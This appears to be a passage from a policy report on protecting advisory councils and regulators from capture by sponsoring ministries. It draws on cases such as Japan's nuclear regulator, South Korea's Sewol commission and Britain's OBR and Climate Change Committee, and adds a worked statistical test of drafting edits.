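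Under the plan that four commissioners voted for, the NRA will have to approve a reactor's continued operation after 30 years and then every ten years. Yamanaka defended the change, saying it would let the regulator respond faster to new knowledge. The vote was lawful because the founding act requires only a majority. It also shows that at least one commissioner felt free to oppose a plan that METI, the secretariat and the chairman all supported.

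### Staff on loan from industry

The no-return rule covers government offices but not companies. In *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (January 2026), CNIC objected to the number of people seconded to the NRA from private employers. It found that the number had grown considerably since 2012, although it accepted that their share of the NRA's 1,064 employees was not particularly high. Some came from companies that the NRA regulates, or from their subcontractors, and worked in licensing departments and regional offices.

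Government rules already bar these people from working on matters that concern their own employer, but an engineer from one power company could still assess another company's reactor and want lenient standards for the whole industry. However, CNIC did not identify any decision that a secondee had influenced, and a regulator needs people who know how reactors work. In *原子力安全規制・原子力防災の充実・強化等に関する提言* (June 2023), a ruling-party panel had asked for more staff exchanges with universities and industry. It also wanted the secretariat to draft safety rulings and the commissioners only to judge the drafts. Together, these changes would give the secretariat more influence and bring in more of its staff from industry.

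In *劣化する原子力規制*, a presentation for the environmental group FoE Japan, Mitsuta (2026) complains that the NRA repeatedly meets an industry association but never meets critical experts or citizens' groups.

### The Sewol commission's law and decree

The ferry Sewol sank off South Korea on 16 April 2014, killing 304 people, most of them high school students on a trip. A special act that November created a commission to find out why the ship had capsized and who was responsible. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2014) lists articles in the act on the independence of the commission and its commissioners, the job security of commissioners and staff, the maximum number of employees, and the loan of public officials.

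The government filled in the details by a decree that the Ministry of Oceans and Fisheries drafted. The ministry was responsible for shipping, so it was setting up the staff of a body that would have to judge the ministry's own work.

The act provided for a staff of 120, but the draft decree of March 2015 gave the commission 90. According to the Hankyoreh editorial *Can’t let the government get away with whittling away Sewol investigation committee* (2015), the ministry also wanted to place the investigators under an administrative secretariat and downgrade the division working on public safety. A career civil servant would head an office that planned and coordinated everything, including the investigation. The ministry published the draft without notifying the commission, saying that discussions had finished and the commission already knew everything.

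The Hankyoreh opposed the draft and did not explain why the ministry preferred this structure. But the plan could have given ministry officials control over the investigation without changing the act's articles on independence. Commissioners would have kept their seats and votes while a civil servant directed the investigators' work.

### Reports to the ministry and empty posts

Some of the officials on loan to the commission reported on it to the oceans ministry. The Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reconstructed this from trial records kept by a task force of Lawyers for a Democratic Society. In January 2015 Yoon Hak-bae, then a secretary to President Park Geun-hye, ordered the creation of a group chat for 14 people from the ministry who worked on the disaster. They monitored the commission and reported on it every day. One of them, Im Hyeon-taek, was on loan from the ministry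 to support the commission, and senior officials praised him in the chat for the information he shared. When a colleague wrote that the ministry should keep its blade sharp, meaning it should try to cut the commission's budget, Im answered that several ministries should act together.

Another secondee, the commission's head of general affairs, admitted giving reports on the commission's activities to the ministry and to police intelligence officers. The official told the court, "I tried to be faithful to my position". Im called following the orders shameful but said he had not thought it was illegal.

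Unlike these officials, the secondees at the European Commission mostly took on the outlook of the body they worked for. The difference is unsurprising, because the Sewol commission was investigating the officials' home ministry and the president's office was giving orders. The testimony is better evidence than a survey in one respect, because the witnesses were describing conduct that embarrassed them.

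The government could also control the commission by withholding staff. The final decree allowed the commission to grow from 90 to 120 people from 12 November 2015. In October, the commission had tried to start investigating where President Park had been during the sinking. A later state commission on social disasters alleged in April 2020 that the president's office had then told ministries to hold back 17 to 19 officials, including the director who was to lead the investigation. Jeong's *Sewol Special Investigation Committee Requests Investigation of 19 Park Administration Officials* reports that no more officials arrived before the first phase of the ferry commission's work ended. The later commission said it had 256 pieces of evidence and had questioned 28 people.

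If the allegation is true, the commission lost more than half of the 30 extra staff it was due to receive. Its supporters, who had complained in March that officials would have too much power over it, were now objecting that officials had not come. These complaints are consistent, because a body that must borrow its staff depends on the government both to choose them and to send them.

### What the courts decided

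Prosecutors brought two cases. The first, in 2018, accused Yoon, who had meanwhile become vice minister of oceans and fisheries, of ordering ministry officials to devise and carry out measures against the commission. A district court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, suspended for two years, and a higher court reduced the term to six months with the same suspension. The Supreme Court overturned that verdict and sent the case back to the higher court, which imposed one year, again suspended for two years. The Supreme Court finalized this sentence on 16 April 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Suspended prison term finalized for ex-oceans vice minister for interfering with Sewol* (2024).

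Four other former senior officials faced charges connected with the interference. Cho Yoon-sun, a former senior secretary to the president, received a final sentence of six months, suspended for a year. The courts acquitted the other three, including the president's former chief of staff, Lee Byung-kee, and a former oceans minister. Prosecutors did not pursue the officials who had carried out the orders, because those officials counted as people subjected to the abuse of authority.

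The second case began in May 2020 and concerned the withheld staff. Prosecutors also accused the defendants of halting the appointment of the investigation's director, stopping talks on extending the commission's work and having someone draft a paper on replacing its deputy chairman. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of all eight defendants still before it, according to Asia Economy's *Acquittal Finalized for Charges of Obstructing Special Committee Investigation*. One of the eight was Yoon, who has a conviction from the first case. An appeal court had already acquitted a ninth defendant, a former deputy chairman of the commission.

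The courts' reasons were partly about the evidence. The prosecution's main witness on the withheld staff had no direct experience of much of what they described, and the appeal court could not tell which ministries had received an instruction to withhold staff. On the halted appointment, it found no proof that the defendants had colluded or had the awareness that the crime requires. The allegation about the 17 to 19 officials therefore remains unproved, but the judges did not find that the ministries had sent everyone they should have.

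The other reason was legal. South Korean law makes it a crime for officials to abuse their authority by obstructing someone's exercise of a right. The appeal court ruled that the commission's power to investigate was a general official power, too abstract to count as such a right, and the Supreme Court agreed that it did not count. Even with better evidence, prosecutors might have struggled to convict anyone of obstructing the commission itself. In the first case, they had accused Yoon of giving improper orders to ministry officials.

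### What the two laws left open

| | Nuclear Regulation Authority | Sewol commission |
|---|---|---|
| Protected by law | Commissioners' appointment and tenure; a ban on staff moving to offices that promote nuclear energy | The commission's independence; job security for commissioners and staff |
| Left open | Who rises to the top of the secretariat; what its officials discuss with METI | How the government organises the staff; whether ministries send the people they promised |
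| Established | Seven meetings without minutes, six of them before the commissioners had asked for anything | Yoon ordered ministry officials to interfere; secondees admitted reporting to the ministry |
| Disputed or unproved | Whether the meetings were coordination and changed the decision | Whether the president's office had 17 to 19 officials withheld |

The South Korean case is more serious but probably less typical. The commission was a personal threat to the president, as few advisory councils are, and the orders came from the president's office. Councils are much more likely to encounter contacts like those in Japan, which looked more like office routine. Officials who dealt with each other regularly kept each other informed, and most of them seem to have thought this was how government works.

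Neither body's own members discovered what was happening. Yamanaka could legally give the secretariat orders, but he could not have stopped meetings he did not know about. In Japan, the public learned of the meetings from a leaked slide. The South Korean group chat disappeared in November 2015, when one of the ministry's papers on dealing with the commission became public.

The NRA's no-return rule would have only partly helped the Sewol commission. Secondees who could not return to the oceans ministry would have had less reason to report to it, but even fewer officials might have agreed to join. The rule also does not help a body fill posts that ministries leave empty. The Sewol commission would have needed the money and the legal right to hire its own investigators for those posts when the promised officials did not arrive.

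## Limiting secondment and checking for capture

Few councils can afford to hire all the staff they need, so their founders usually have to combine several partial rules on secondment. Each rule has a drawback, and the ministry can still get around it in some way.

New Zealand restricts secondment only lightly. Ministers can set up advisory committees without legislation, and the minister's department usually funds and administers them. Under guidance from the country's Public Service Commission (2025), a committee may use seconded officials to develop advice "independent from the agency perspective", but its terms of reference should specifically provide for this. Someone therefore has to decide on secondment before the work starts, and outsiders can check the decision.

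The guidance sets no limit on how many officials may come from the sponsoring ministry and leaves open who appraises them and where they go next. The Commission relies on the quality of the people appointed, the terms of reference, and committees usually reporting to the minister rather than the department's chief executive. Reporting to the minister does little to protect secondees, who will work for the chief executive again when they return.

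### How the Office for Budget Responsibility replaced its Treasury staff

When Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) began, all its staff came from the Treasury, the ministry it was meant to be independent of. The government set it up in May 2010 to take economic and budget forecasts out of ministers' hands. It is not quite an advisory council, because it produces the official forecasts and may not comment on the merits of policies. But a small committee of experts leads it, and the Treasury has a strong interest in what they conclude.

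In *Establishing the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2010), Budd, Dicks and Parker described their few weeks in charge of the interim OBR, when all eight members of their secretariat were Treasury employees. They wrote that no minister had taken part in the forecasts, but that working inside the Treasury with its officials had made some people doubt the OBR's independence.

Some Treasury officials had helped with the forecast while advising the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, on the budget. Budd and colleagues saw no conflict of interest, because officials had a duty to do both jobs as well as they could. This seems too trusting, since an official who has recommended spending cuts has some reason to hope that the forecast will show them working.

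The OBR could not replace everyone who worked on the forecasts. At its peak, a forecast involved more than 100 people in the Treasury, the tax authority and the welfare department, most of whom spent the rest of the year on other work. Hiring its own staff for all this work would have cost too much, and they would have had little to do between budgets. Budd and colleagues therefore recommended moving the core forecasting posts to the OBR, recruiting outsiders, and keeping some Treasury officials for their knowledge of the public finances. Some participants at a seminar they held in June 2010 would have accepted less accurate forecasts in return for more independence.

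By November the core forecasters had moved, according to HM Treasury's *Government response to the House of Commons Treasury Committee* (2010). They reported to the OBR's chair, and the government agreed that the OBR alone should hire and dismiss its staff.

Members of the House of Lords still disagreed about whether civil servants should work for the OBR at all. Hansard's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Bill [HL] Debate* (2010) records that 12 Treasury staff were then working for it. Lord Barnett and Lord Peston proposed barring civil servants from its staff. Peston was "categorically" against secondment from the Treasury, because he did not think the OBR could call Treasury officials on loan its own staff. Lord Turnbull, once the Treasury's most senior official, replied that making people resign from the civil service would cause trouble over pensions and seniority and make it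 harder to assemble a good team. He added that the bill already required the OBR to work objectively, transparently and impartially.

The OBR eventually got most of what Peston wanted without the ban he proposed. It had 55 staff at the end of March 2026, according to the OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). All were civil servants, but only three were on short-term contracts or on loan from other departments. The OBR advertises vacancies openly where possible and accepts applications from outside the civil service, according to the *Budget Responsibility Committee* page on its website.

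The Treasury still has some hold over the OBR. It sets the OBR's budget and sells it personnel, finance and IT services. Pay and bonuses for the OBR's senior civil servants follow Treasury appraisal processes. When Richard Hughes resigned as chair in December 2025, after outsiders got early access to a forecast through the OBR's website, his contract required him to seek approval from the Treasury's top official before taking another job. Such rules are meant to prevent conflicts of interest, but this one gave the ministry whose figures Hughes had been checking a say in his next job.

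The OBR's *External reviews* summarises a 2014 review that credited the OBR with reducing perceptions of bias in forecasts, and a 2020 review that found less bias in the forecasts themselves. It is hard to say how much the change in staffing contributed, because within about a year the OBR also left the Treasury building and gained a statutory basis, and a parliamentary committee gained a veto over the appointment of its leaders.

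### Hiring, caps and loans from elsewhere

In its *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) recommends that the leaders of fiscal councils, which monitor governments' budgets, have full freedom to hire and dismiss staff. They should choose staff by open competition on merit. When Northern Ireland drafted a bill for its fiscal council, OECD (2025) found that the bill had no explicit safeguards for hiring qualified and non-partisan staff.

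Employing permanent staff instead of secondees costs money. In 2025–26 the OBR spent about £5 million on pay, pensions and social security, including its committee members' pay, or about £100,000 for each of its roughly 50 full-time posts. Most of Britain's arm's-length advisory bodies receive less than £5 million in total. Open recruitment also does not guarantee staff without ties to the ministry. The best applicants for a job on pensions policy may come from the pensions ministry and hope to return there. The OECD accepts such moves because most fiscal councils are too small to offer a career. It advises care over conflicts of interest but does not cap these moves or bar staff from returning to their ministry.

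Small councils can share a secretariat. The Cabinet Office's guide to good practice for advisory bodies describes the Office of Manpower Economics, where about 30 civil servants served eight pay review bodies. That is fewer than four people per body, but the bodies could share researchers, and staff could cover for one another. One chair told the Cabinet Office that he could point to the separate secretariat as a sign of his body's independence. However, the office was still part of the business department. A government that cuts a shared secretariat also weakens several councils at once.

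Councils can also borrow staff from one another. Some Dutch councils were doing so by 2015, according to *Evaluatie Kaderwet Adviescolleges* (2015), the government's fourth evaluation of its framework act on advisory councils. These staff already know how to work for a group of outside experts, though they may not know much about the borrowing council's subject.

If a council must take staff from its sponsoring ministry, the founding text can cap their share of the secretariat. A limit of one third would allow a secretariat of nine to have three ministry officials, which is probably enough to explain how the ministry works. No research shows that one third is the right number. This limit would be a considerable change for Norway's commissions, which on average took about half of their secretaries from the ministry that appointed them. The cap's main drawback is in a crisis, when the ministry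 may be the only place that can send ten analysts within days. The founding text could let the chair suspend the cap for three months, with a public notice.

Ministries can evade a cap on secondees quite easily. They can lend people from an agency they control, or lend one official full time in place of two half-time ones, so a cap should count hours and include the ministry's agencies. Ministry officials can also work for the council without being seconded. The 100 or more officials who contributed to the OBR's early forecasts from their own desks would not have appeared in any count of its secretariat.

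Officials from other ministries are a safer choice, but they take longer to learn the subject, and some will bring their own ministry's disputes to the council. An official seconded from the finance ministry, for instance, is hardly neutral about spending.

Bringing in a few outsiders may not make a council much more independent if the sponsoring ministry still supplies the core of the team. The Treasury's temporary Office for Value for Money, which closed in late 2025, had an independent chair and up to 15 full-time staff. According to HM Treasury's *Evaluation of the Office for Value for Money* (2025), it combined civil servants based in the Treasury with secondees from bodies such as the National Audit Office, which audits the government for Parliament and whose staff do not depend on the Treasury for promotion. But the chair worked only one or two days a week, so he had limited time to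 supervise a team based in the ministry. There was nothing improper about this arrangement in a unit set up to advise the Treasury from within, but an outside council that copied it would have a weak claim to independent staff.

### Careers, contacts and drafts

A council that can fund only one appointment of its own should probably hire the chief of staff, who decides who drafts each chapter, what the members see and how long they have to read it. A secondee who quietly drops an option that is awkward for the ministry then has to get the draft past a manager who does not work there. However, an outsider may need a year to learn whom to contact, and the council may end up hiring from the ministry anyway.

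The OBR's first chief of staff, Tom Josephs, had spent the previous ten years at the Treasury. He later worked for the International Monetary Fund, ran the Treasury's fiscal group from 2019, and now sits on the committee that leads the OBR. His career shows that a council's own employee can have much the same career prospects as a secondee. It is not evidence of bias, and few people can know the public finances better than he does.

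The chair can also take over secondees' appraisals, so that they are judged by the person they work for. In 2010 the House of Commons Treasury Committee proposed extending this idea to officials who helped with forecasts while staying in their departments, by including a comment from the OBR in their yearly appraisals. HM Treasury replied that it was exploring ways to reflect the quality and objectivity of these officials' information in appraisals. The main burden on a council is the chair's time, since an honest appraisal requires knowing who did what. A secondee may also start flattering the chair instead of the ministry, and the home ministry can still promote someone else despite a glowing appraisal.

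A bar on return, like the one at Japan's nuclear regulator, deals with promotion more directly. For an advisory council, a permanent bar would turn a two-year loan into a change of career, and many good officials would refuse. A delay of two or three years is milder, but another ministry has to agree to employ the officials in the meantime. The drafter also has to decide how much of the home ministry the delay covers. A delay covering only the division that asked for the advice lets a secondee return to a neighbouring division, but one covering the whole ministry may leave a specialist in flood defence with nowhere suitable to go.

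Councils can keep a log of contacts with the home ministry. The OBR publishes one that gives the date, people, type and purpose of each contact. Its *Log of substantive contact* (2020) includes an email of 17 August in which the Chancellor's office told the OBR when it might publish the forecast. The log covers only Treasury ministers, their special advisers and their private offices, so it would not include an OBR economist's call to an ordinary Treasury official about a draft.

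This limit makes sense for the OBR, whose staff constantly exchange figures with other departments. Recording every call would take hours and produce a list nobody would read. But in a council with secondees, their calls to ordinary colleagues at the ministry are the most likely way for unfinished conclusions to reach it. A workable rule would exempt requests for data and require staff to record any discussion of what the council might recommend. Staff could still hide a call, so the rule would mainly change the behaviour of officials who had never thought of these conversations as a problem.

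Finally, members can write more of the report themselves. The nine members of the imaginary Coastal Defence Council have 72 working days a year between them. If a finished page takes half a day, a 100-page report would take 50 of those days, which is too many, but ten pages of findings and recommendations would take five. Members should write these before the staff draft the final chapters, so that the officials have to support the members' conclusions or openly explain why they cannot. A busy member may still ask the secretary for notes and paste them in. The chair can make this less likely by having two members write each section.

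### Counting staff and pages

Counting staff, the usual first step in judging an existing council, can be misleading. Suppose the invented Coastal Defence Council, after a small reform, has ten staff: four it hired itself and six on loan from the water ministry. The ministry therefore supplies 60% of the staff.

The council then produces a 100-page report comparing sea walls with moving villages inland. The files show that the ministry's officials wrote the first drafts of 80 pages. Their share of the drafting is therefore 80%, which is 20 percentage points higher than their share of the headcount. On average, each official drafted about 13 pages, while each of the council's own analysts drafted 5. If a cap reduced the number of officials to three, they would still draft 40 pages at the same rate.

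The next step is to check which pages the seconded officials wrote. Their 80 pages may be mostly harmless description if the council's analysts drafted the cost comparison and the recommendations. But if the analysts drafted only the history of the coastline and the glossary, the officials wrote everything that could affect the decision, and 80% understates their influence. A single line can also affect the decision more than a whole chapter if it sets the period for comparing costs.

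The uneven split may have an innocent explanation. Experienced officials often write faster, and the analysts may have spent their time checking the cost model. The count shows who could have influenced the report, so it is a good guide to which passages to check more closely.

### Testing the edits

Drafts can show more than staff lists because they record what officials did with the members' text. In the same invented example, suppose the ministry's officials revised the members' draft of the findings, and an outside reviewer has both versions.

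The reviewer first writes down the ministry's position, in this case that higher walls are cheaper and safer than relocation, using only documents written before the members' draft. The reviewer then lists every edit by the officials that changes a finding, a figure or a recommendation. Another person, who does not know who made the edits, marks whether each one moves the text towards the ministry's position, away from it or neither. Excluding the edits that do neither leaves 12, of which 10 move towards the ministry's position and 2 move away.

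The test is how often 10 or more of the 12 edits would go towards the ministry if each were equally likely to go either way. With two possible directions for each edit, there are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences. The calculation includes 11 and 12 edits towards the ministry as well as 10, because those results would have been even more striking.

| Edits towards the ministry's position | Number of sequences |
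|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 66 |
| 11 of 12 | 12 |
| 12 of 12 | 1 |
| 10 or more | 79 |

There are 66 ways to choose which two of the 12 edits go the other way (12 × 11 ÷ 2). The probability of 10 or more is therefore 79/4,096, or about 2%.

Coin tosses would produce such a result about 2% of the time, which is not the same as a 2% chance that the officials are innocent. A reviewer who tested 50 secretariats whose edits really were like coin tosses should expect about one to look this bad.

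Comparing edits to coin tosses is also a poor fit, because officials may be correcting errors that lean one way. If the members are ecologists who have never priced a relocation, they will probably underestimate its cost, and an honest correction will make walls look better. If each honest correction had a 75% chance of favouring the ministry's position, 10 or more of the 12 edits would do so about 39% of the time, so that result would be no cause for suspicion.

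The edits are also not independent of one another. An official who changes the comparison period from 50 years to 25 has to change every figure that depends on it. If nine of the ten edits towards the ministry follow from that one decision, the officials made only four separate decisions, two towards the ministry and two away. If each decision were equally likely to go either way, two or more of the four would go the ministry's way 69% of the time. The reviewer should therefore group edits that share a cause before counting them. The decision about the period may still be wrong, and it may matter more than everything else in the report, but counting edits cannot show either.

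Shared training is harder to rule out. If the officials are economists and so are some of the council's outside experts, both might make the same edits because they learned the same methods. Comparing the officials' edits with those of the council's own analysts helps. If the analysts also move the text towards the ministry's position in 10 of 12 edits, working for the ministry explains little. If the analysts' edits split six and six, the officials look more suspect, but 12 edits per group is not many. Even if the two groups edited in the same way, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in ten. Comparing edits across several reports would give a firmer answer.

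A balanced result is not much reassurance either, because officials who write the first draft have no need to edit it in their favour, and the test cannot detect an option that nobody wrote down. If ministry officials drafted 80 of a report's 100 pages, the test covers at most the 20 pages others wrote.

### Separating warning signs from evidence

The interim OBR would have failed any test based on staff numbers, since its whole secretariat came from the Treasury. Yet the National Audit Office concluded in 2010 that the OBR had arrived independently at the key assumptions in its forecasts. HM Treasury reproduces the auditors' six criteria. They asked whether the OBR's committee:

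- had full discretion over its judgements
- had unrestricted access to data and analysis
- controlled enough resources to form a sound judgement
- effectively challenged the information and advice it received
- reached its views independently of officials and ministers
- controlled the content and release of its reports.

These criteria would suit most advisory councils. A reviewer can check the fourth by asking for examples of advice that the members rejected. The criteria are less useful for detecting a shared outlook, because members who sincerely agree with the officials around them have no reason to challenge those officials.

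Forecasts are easier to check than most advice because reviewers can compare them with what happened and will eventually see if a forecaster is too optimistic year after year. Nobody can wait 50 years to find out whether the Coastal Defence Council was right about sea walls, so someone else has to examine its reasoning. The OECD suggests that outside experts or a similar council from another country could review selected pieces of work.

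British law requires an outside review of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) at least every five years, and the OBR's non-executive members choose the reviewer. In 2015 the Chancellor also asked the Treasury's chief economic adviser to review the OBR. Whatever the merits of that review, a ministry is the wrong body to certify a council's independence from that ministry.

The checklist below pairs each warning sign with evidence that would strengthen it. One item in the right-hand column may show that a ministry influenced one report. To establish capture, a reviewer should look for the same pattern in several reports, preferably on different questions.

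| Warning sign | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Most of the staff come from the sponsoring ministry | Members can identify conclusions that staff changed without their agreement |
| The ministry's officials draft the findings and recommendations | An outside expert with the same data finds serious options missing, or errors that mostly favour the ministry |
| Their edits mostly move towards the ministry's position | The edits lack support in the data, and staff from elsewhere do not make similar ones |
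| The home ministry appraises and promotes the secondees | Messages or testimony show that managers rewarded or punished them for what the council wrote |
| Staff discuss unfinished advice with the ministry and keep no record | Drafts and messages show that the ministry asked for a change and the staff made it without telling the members |

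## Publishing advice and tracking the government's response

A reviewer can count edits or compare drafts only if somebody has kept the papers and will hand them over. Most people who rely on a council's advice, including members of parliament, will never ask for its papers and see only what the council or the ministry publishes. A ministry that failed to soften a report can still release it on the last working day before Christmas, or never publish it. The founding law should therefore specify what the council publishes and when, and what the government must do afterwards.

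### What to publish and who can delay it

The council should publish its advice itself, a fixed period after giving the text to the minister. Two weeks gives ministers time to prepare a reply without letting them shelve the report. If the ministry wants to check a draft for factual errors, the council can publish the ministry's comments with the report, which will make officials more careful about what they submit.

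Readers also need the evidence behind the advice. If the imaginary Coastal Defence Council releases only its conclusion that sea walls are cheaper, readers have to trust it. Releasing the cost model too would let an outside economist quickly discover that the result depends on stopping the calculation after 25 years.

Minutes should record which officials attended, what they asked for and which options the council dropped, but they don't need to attribute every remark. Members' declarations of interests should be published before the first meeting, because by the time of the final report it is too late to replace anyone.

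The Institute for Government advises departments to give standing advisory bodies clear guidance on how to record disagreements. A simple rule would let any member add a signed two-page dissent to a report and would bar the secretariat from editing that dissent. Chairs have some reason to dislike this, since a minister can quote the minority to dismiss the majority. But members who cannot dissent will bargain for vaguer wording, and vague advice is even easier to dismiss. A reviewer can also use repeated dissents on the same subject to decide where to look for capture.

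Ministers sometimes have a good reason to delay publishing a report. A report on a weak bank could start a run on it, for example, and one on airport security could help an attacker. The law should list the acceptable reasons, which should not include embarrassment, and limit each delay to perhaps 30 days. It should also require ministers to announce when they are holding a report back. Somebody outside the sponsoring ministry should approve any extension.

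### Open meetings in the United States

The Federal Advisory Committee Act also requires committee meetings to be open to the public. An agency must announce each meeting in the Federal Register, the American government's official gazette. Anyone may file a written statement and, if the agency's rules allow it, speak. The committee must keep detailed minutes of who attended, what they discussed and what they concluded, and the chair must certify that the minutes are accurate. The public can also inspect the committee's reports, agendas, working papers and drafts, except where the Freedom of Information Act exempts them.

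The same Act gives the agency a good deal of control over meetings, although the public can watch them. A federal official must approve each meeting in advance and attend it, and may adjourn it.

An agency head can close all or part of a meeting for reasons such as protecting classified information, trade secrets or personal privacy, but must explain why in writing. Wanting a frank discussion is not a sufficient reason. Until 1976, agencies could close meetings under an exemption that protects frank discussion in the government's internal memoranda, but Congress removed that option.

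The Act also has wider gaps. It does not cover committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. Under the implementing regulations, subcommittees can usually meet in private if they report to a full committee that will properly discuss their work. Members can also meet privately to do research or draft papers. The Act, including its openness rules, does not apply to a panel whose outside participants have no vote or veto.

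### Do open meetings push the real discussion elsewhere?

A toxicologist who has begun to doubt her own earlier work will find it easier to say so to eight colleagues than to a room of lobbyists and reporters. If every full meeting is public, members may settle the difficult points by phone or in a subcommittee and then read out prepared positions in public. This leaves a worse record of how the committee reached its view than if it had met in private and kept good minutes. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because these private conversations leave no record.

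After a court ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to panels of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises federal agencies under contract, Congress gave the Academy separate rules in 1997. Its panels may deliberate in private, but the Academy must name the members and let the public comment on them, hold evidence sessions in public, publish a short summary of each closed meeting, and release the final report. An agency may not use a panel's advice if any agency managed or controlled the panel.

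For most councils, meeting in private and publishing the evidence and reasons for their advice seems better than holding fully open meetings, because members can change their minds without an audience. If members had a right to dissent, readers would also see their disagreements.

The main drawback of closing part of a meeting is that outsiders can't see how officials behave in it. A summary written afterwards won't help much if the ministry's secondees write it. A council with ministry staff in the room should therefore have its members approve the minutes line by line, and should release its drafts after a year or two. By then the drafts won't embarrass members who changed their minds, but reviewers can still use them to see who changed what.

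### Three ways to make a government answer

A minister can still easily ignore published advice by thanking the council and doing nothing. Laws try to prevent this in three main ways.

| Device | What it requires | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to respond | The government answers the recommendations in public, usually by a set date | Promise a decision later |
| Comply or explain | The government follows the advice or gives public reasons for not doing so | Give a reason that would fit any advice |
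| Monitoring by the council | The council reports on what the government has done | Ignore the report, or cut the council's budget |

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act has a weak requirement that the government respond to advice. When a presidential advisory committee makes a public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress within a year what the government proposes to do or why it will do nothing. The Act doesn't require this for committees that advise an ordinary agency.

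Britain's Climate Change Act requires ministers to publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one the Climate Change Committee recommended. The Committee must report to Parliament on progress by 30 June each year, and the government must respond by 15 October, though the Act sets no penalty for a late response.

### The Climate Change Committee's year

In June 2025 the Committee made 43 recommendations to the UK government and 52 to the devolved governments, according to the UK Government's *Progress in reducing emissions*. The reply came on 29 October, the same day that the UK Government (2025) answered another 59 recommendations on adapting to a changing climate. Few readers probably got through all 154 answers.

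The UK Government's *Government response to the Climate Change Committee* (2025) gives more specific answers to some recommendations than to others. The Committee had wanted contingency plans for aviation that included limiting demand. Ministers rejected this idea because they said their evidence showed the industry could reach net zero by 2050 without limits, a claim readers can check. On making electricity cheaper, the government said it would set out its plans "in due course", a phrase it also used about several other subjects.

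The government sometimes answered a different question from the one the Committee asked. When the Committee asked for a comprehensive programme to decarbonise public buildings, the government pointed first to £255 million for solar panels on schools, hospitals and military sites. Solar panels are useful, but they do not replace gas boilers. The government also said existing grants for decarbonising public buildings would continue until 2027/28, but offered no new programme.

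Eight months later, on 24 June, the Climate Change Committee laid *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) before Parliament. The report scores progress on each recommendation. The table shows the scores for the 15 recommendations behind the Committee's ten priority actions for the UK government, and for all the recommendations to the devolved governments. The Scottish scores date from January 2026.

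| Government | Good or moderate progress | Insufficient or no progress | Too early to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (priority actions) | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Scotland | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Wales | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Northern Ireland | 4 | 14 | 0 |

Of the UK government's 15 scores, three were for good progress, four for moderate, five for insufficient and three for none. The areas with no progress included public buildings.

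Governments rate their own responses more generously. In October 2023 ministers said they were partly or fully acting on 85% of the Committee's priority recommendations, but edie's *Government rubbishes CCC’s recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* reports that this was mainly through existing commitments. The next UK government said in *Accelerating to net zero*, its response to the 2024 report, that it was already acting or partially acting on all 35 recommendations, though "partially acting" can cover almost anything, including a consultation.

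The Committee is judging how well others followed its own advice, and it has its own interests. It may mark strictly to keep up the pressure, or generously to stay on good terms with ministers. It deals with this partly by publishing a justification for each score, which the government can dispute.

Reference numbers make the scores easier to follow. The recommendation on cheaper electricity is R2025-046 in both the government's answer and the 2026 report, so readers can trace it from one year to the next. The Committee does not always keep the same number. When it repeated its call for a public buildings programme in 2026, it changed the number from R2025-064 to R2026-010 and added a suggestion about restricting fossil-fuel boilers. A new number makes an old failure look recent, so a council would do better to keep the original until the government acts or the council drops the idea.

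A government can also act on recommendations without solving the problem, so the Committee assesses the government's plans separately. In 2026 it found credible plans for 44% of the emissions cuts needed to meet Britain's international target for 2030, and plans with some risks for another 15%. The government's plan did not cover 17% of the cuts. England's environmental watchdog, the OEP (2026), similarly reports that the government largely accepted its recommendations but remained largely off track to meet its environmental targets.

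### Parliament and the months between reports

The Committee cannot make ministers do anything, so its scores matter mostly if someone with more power uses them. MPs can ask a minister why a recommendation scored "no progress" without needing their own climate model. On 9 September 2026 a committee of MPs questioned the Committee's chief executive about the new report (Environmental Audit Committee, *Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). In November another group of MPs, the ESNZ Committee, which covers energy and net zero, said that the government's failures to act on the Committee's recommendations were damaging Britain's credibility abroad.

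The regular timetable probably helps. Members of the Dutch parliament hardly used their right to request advice, but British MPs get a report every June without having to ask for one.

A yearly report can come too late for a particular decision, so the Committee also intervenes between reports. The British government is reviewing rules that require carmakers to make electric cars a rising share of their sales each year. Carmakers have lobbied for months to lower the 2030 target from 80% to as little as 50% or 60%. In November 2026 the Committee's chair, Nigel Topping, wrote to the transport secretary that weakening the rules would probably make Britain miss its legal climate targets. He relied partly on the government's own impact assessment, which implied that lower targets would increase fuel use by 15 million barrels of oil a year by 2030, according to Primary Ignition's *CCC tells Transport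 Secretary that weakening the ZEV mandate would likely breach* (2026). The carmakers' trade body replied that he had ignored the billions its members were spending on discounts.

The letter was public before ministers had decided. Early publication matters because ministers can change a plan much more easily before announcing it, and because the public can later compare the decision with the advice. A founding law could protect this practice by allowing the council to write to any minister at any time and publish the letter.

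### Comply or explain for Europe's fiscal councils

In 2024 the European Union tried to give fiscal councils similar influence over their governments by amending its directive on national budgetary frameworks, which member states must write into national law. Grevesmühl's *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* lists provisions on the councils' independence and compulsory tasks, along with a comply-or-explain rule for their assessments.

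Comply or explain suits fiscal councils better than it suits the Climate Change Committee. If a council finds that a growth forecast is too high, the finance ministry can lower the forecast or defend it, and everyone can see which it did. It is much less clear what would count as complying with a recommendation to support businesses through the transition to low-carbon production, so governments can keep saying they accept such advice without showing that they have acted on it.

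The government's explanation is the weak point in either case. A finance minister can write that the government "takes a different view of the outlook" without saying why the council was wrong. A national law could require the ministry to answer the council's main reasons, give its own figures, and send both to parliament before the budget vote. The council should then be able to publish a short reply.

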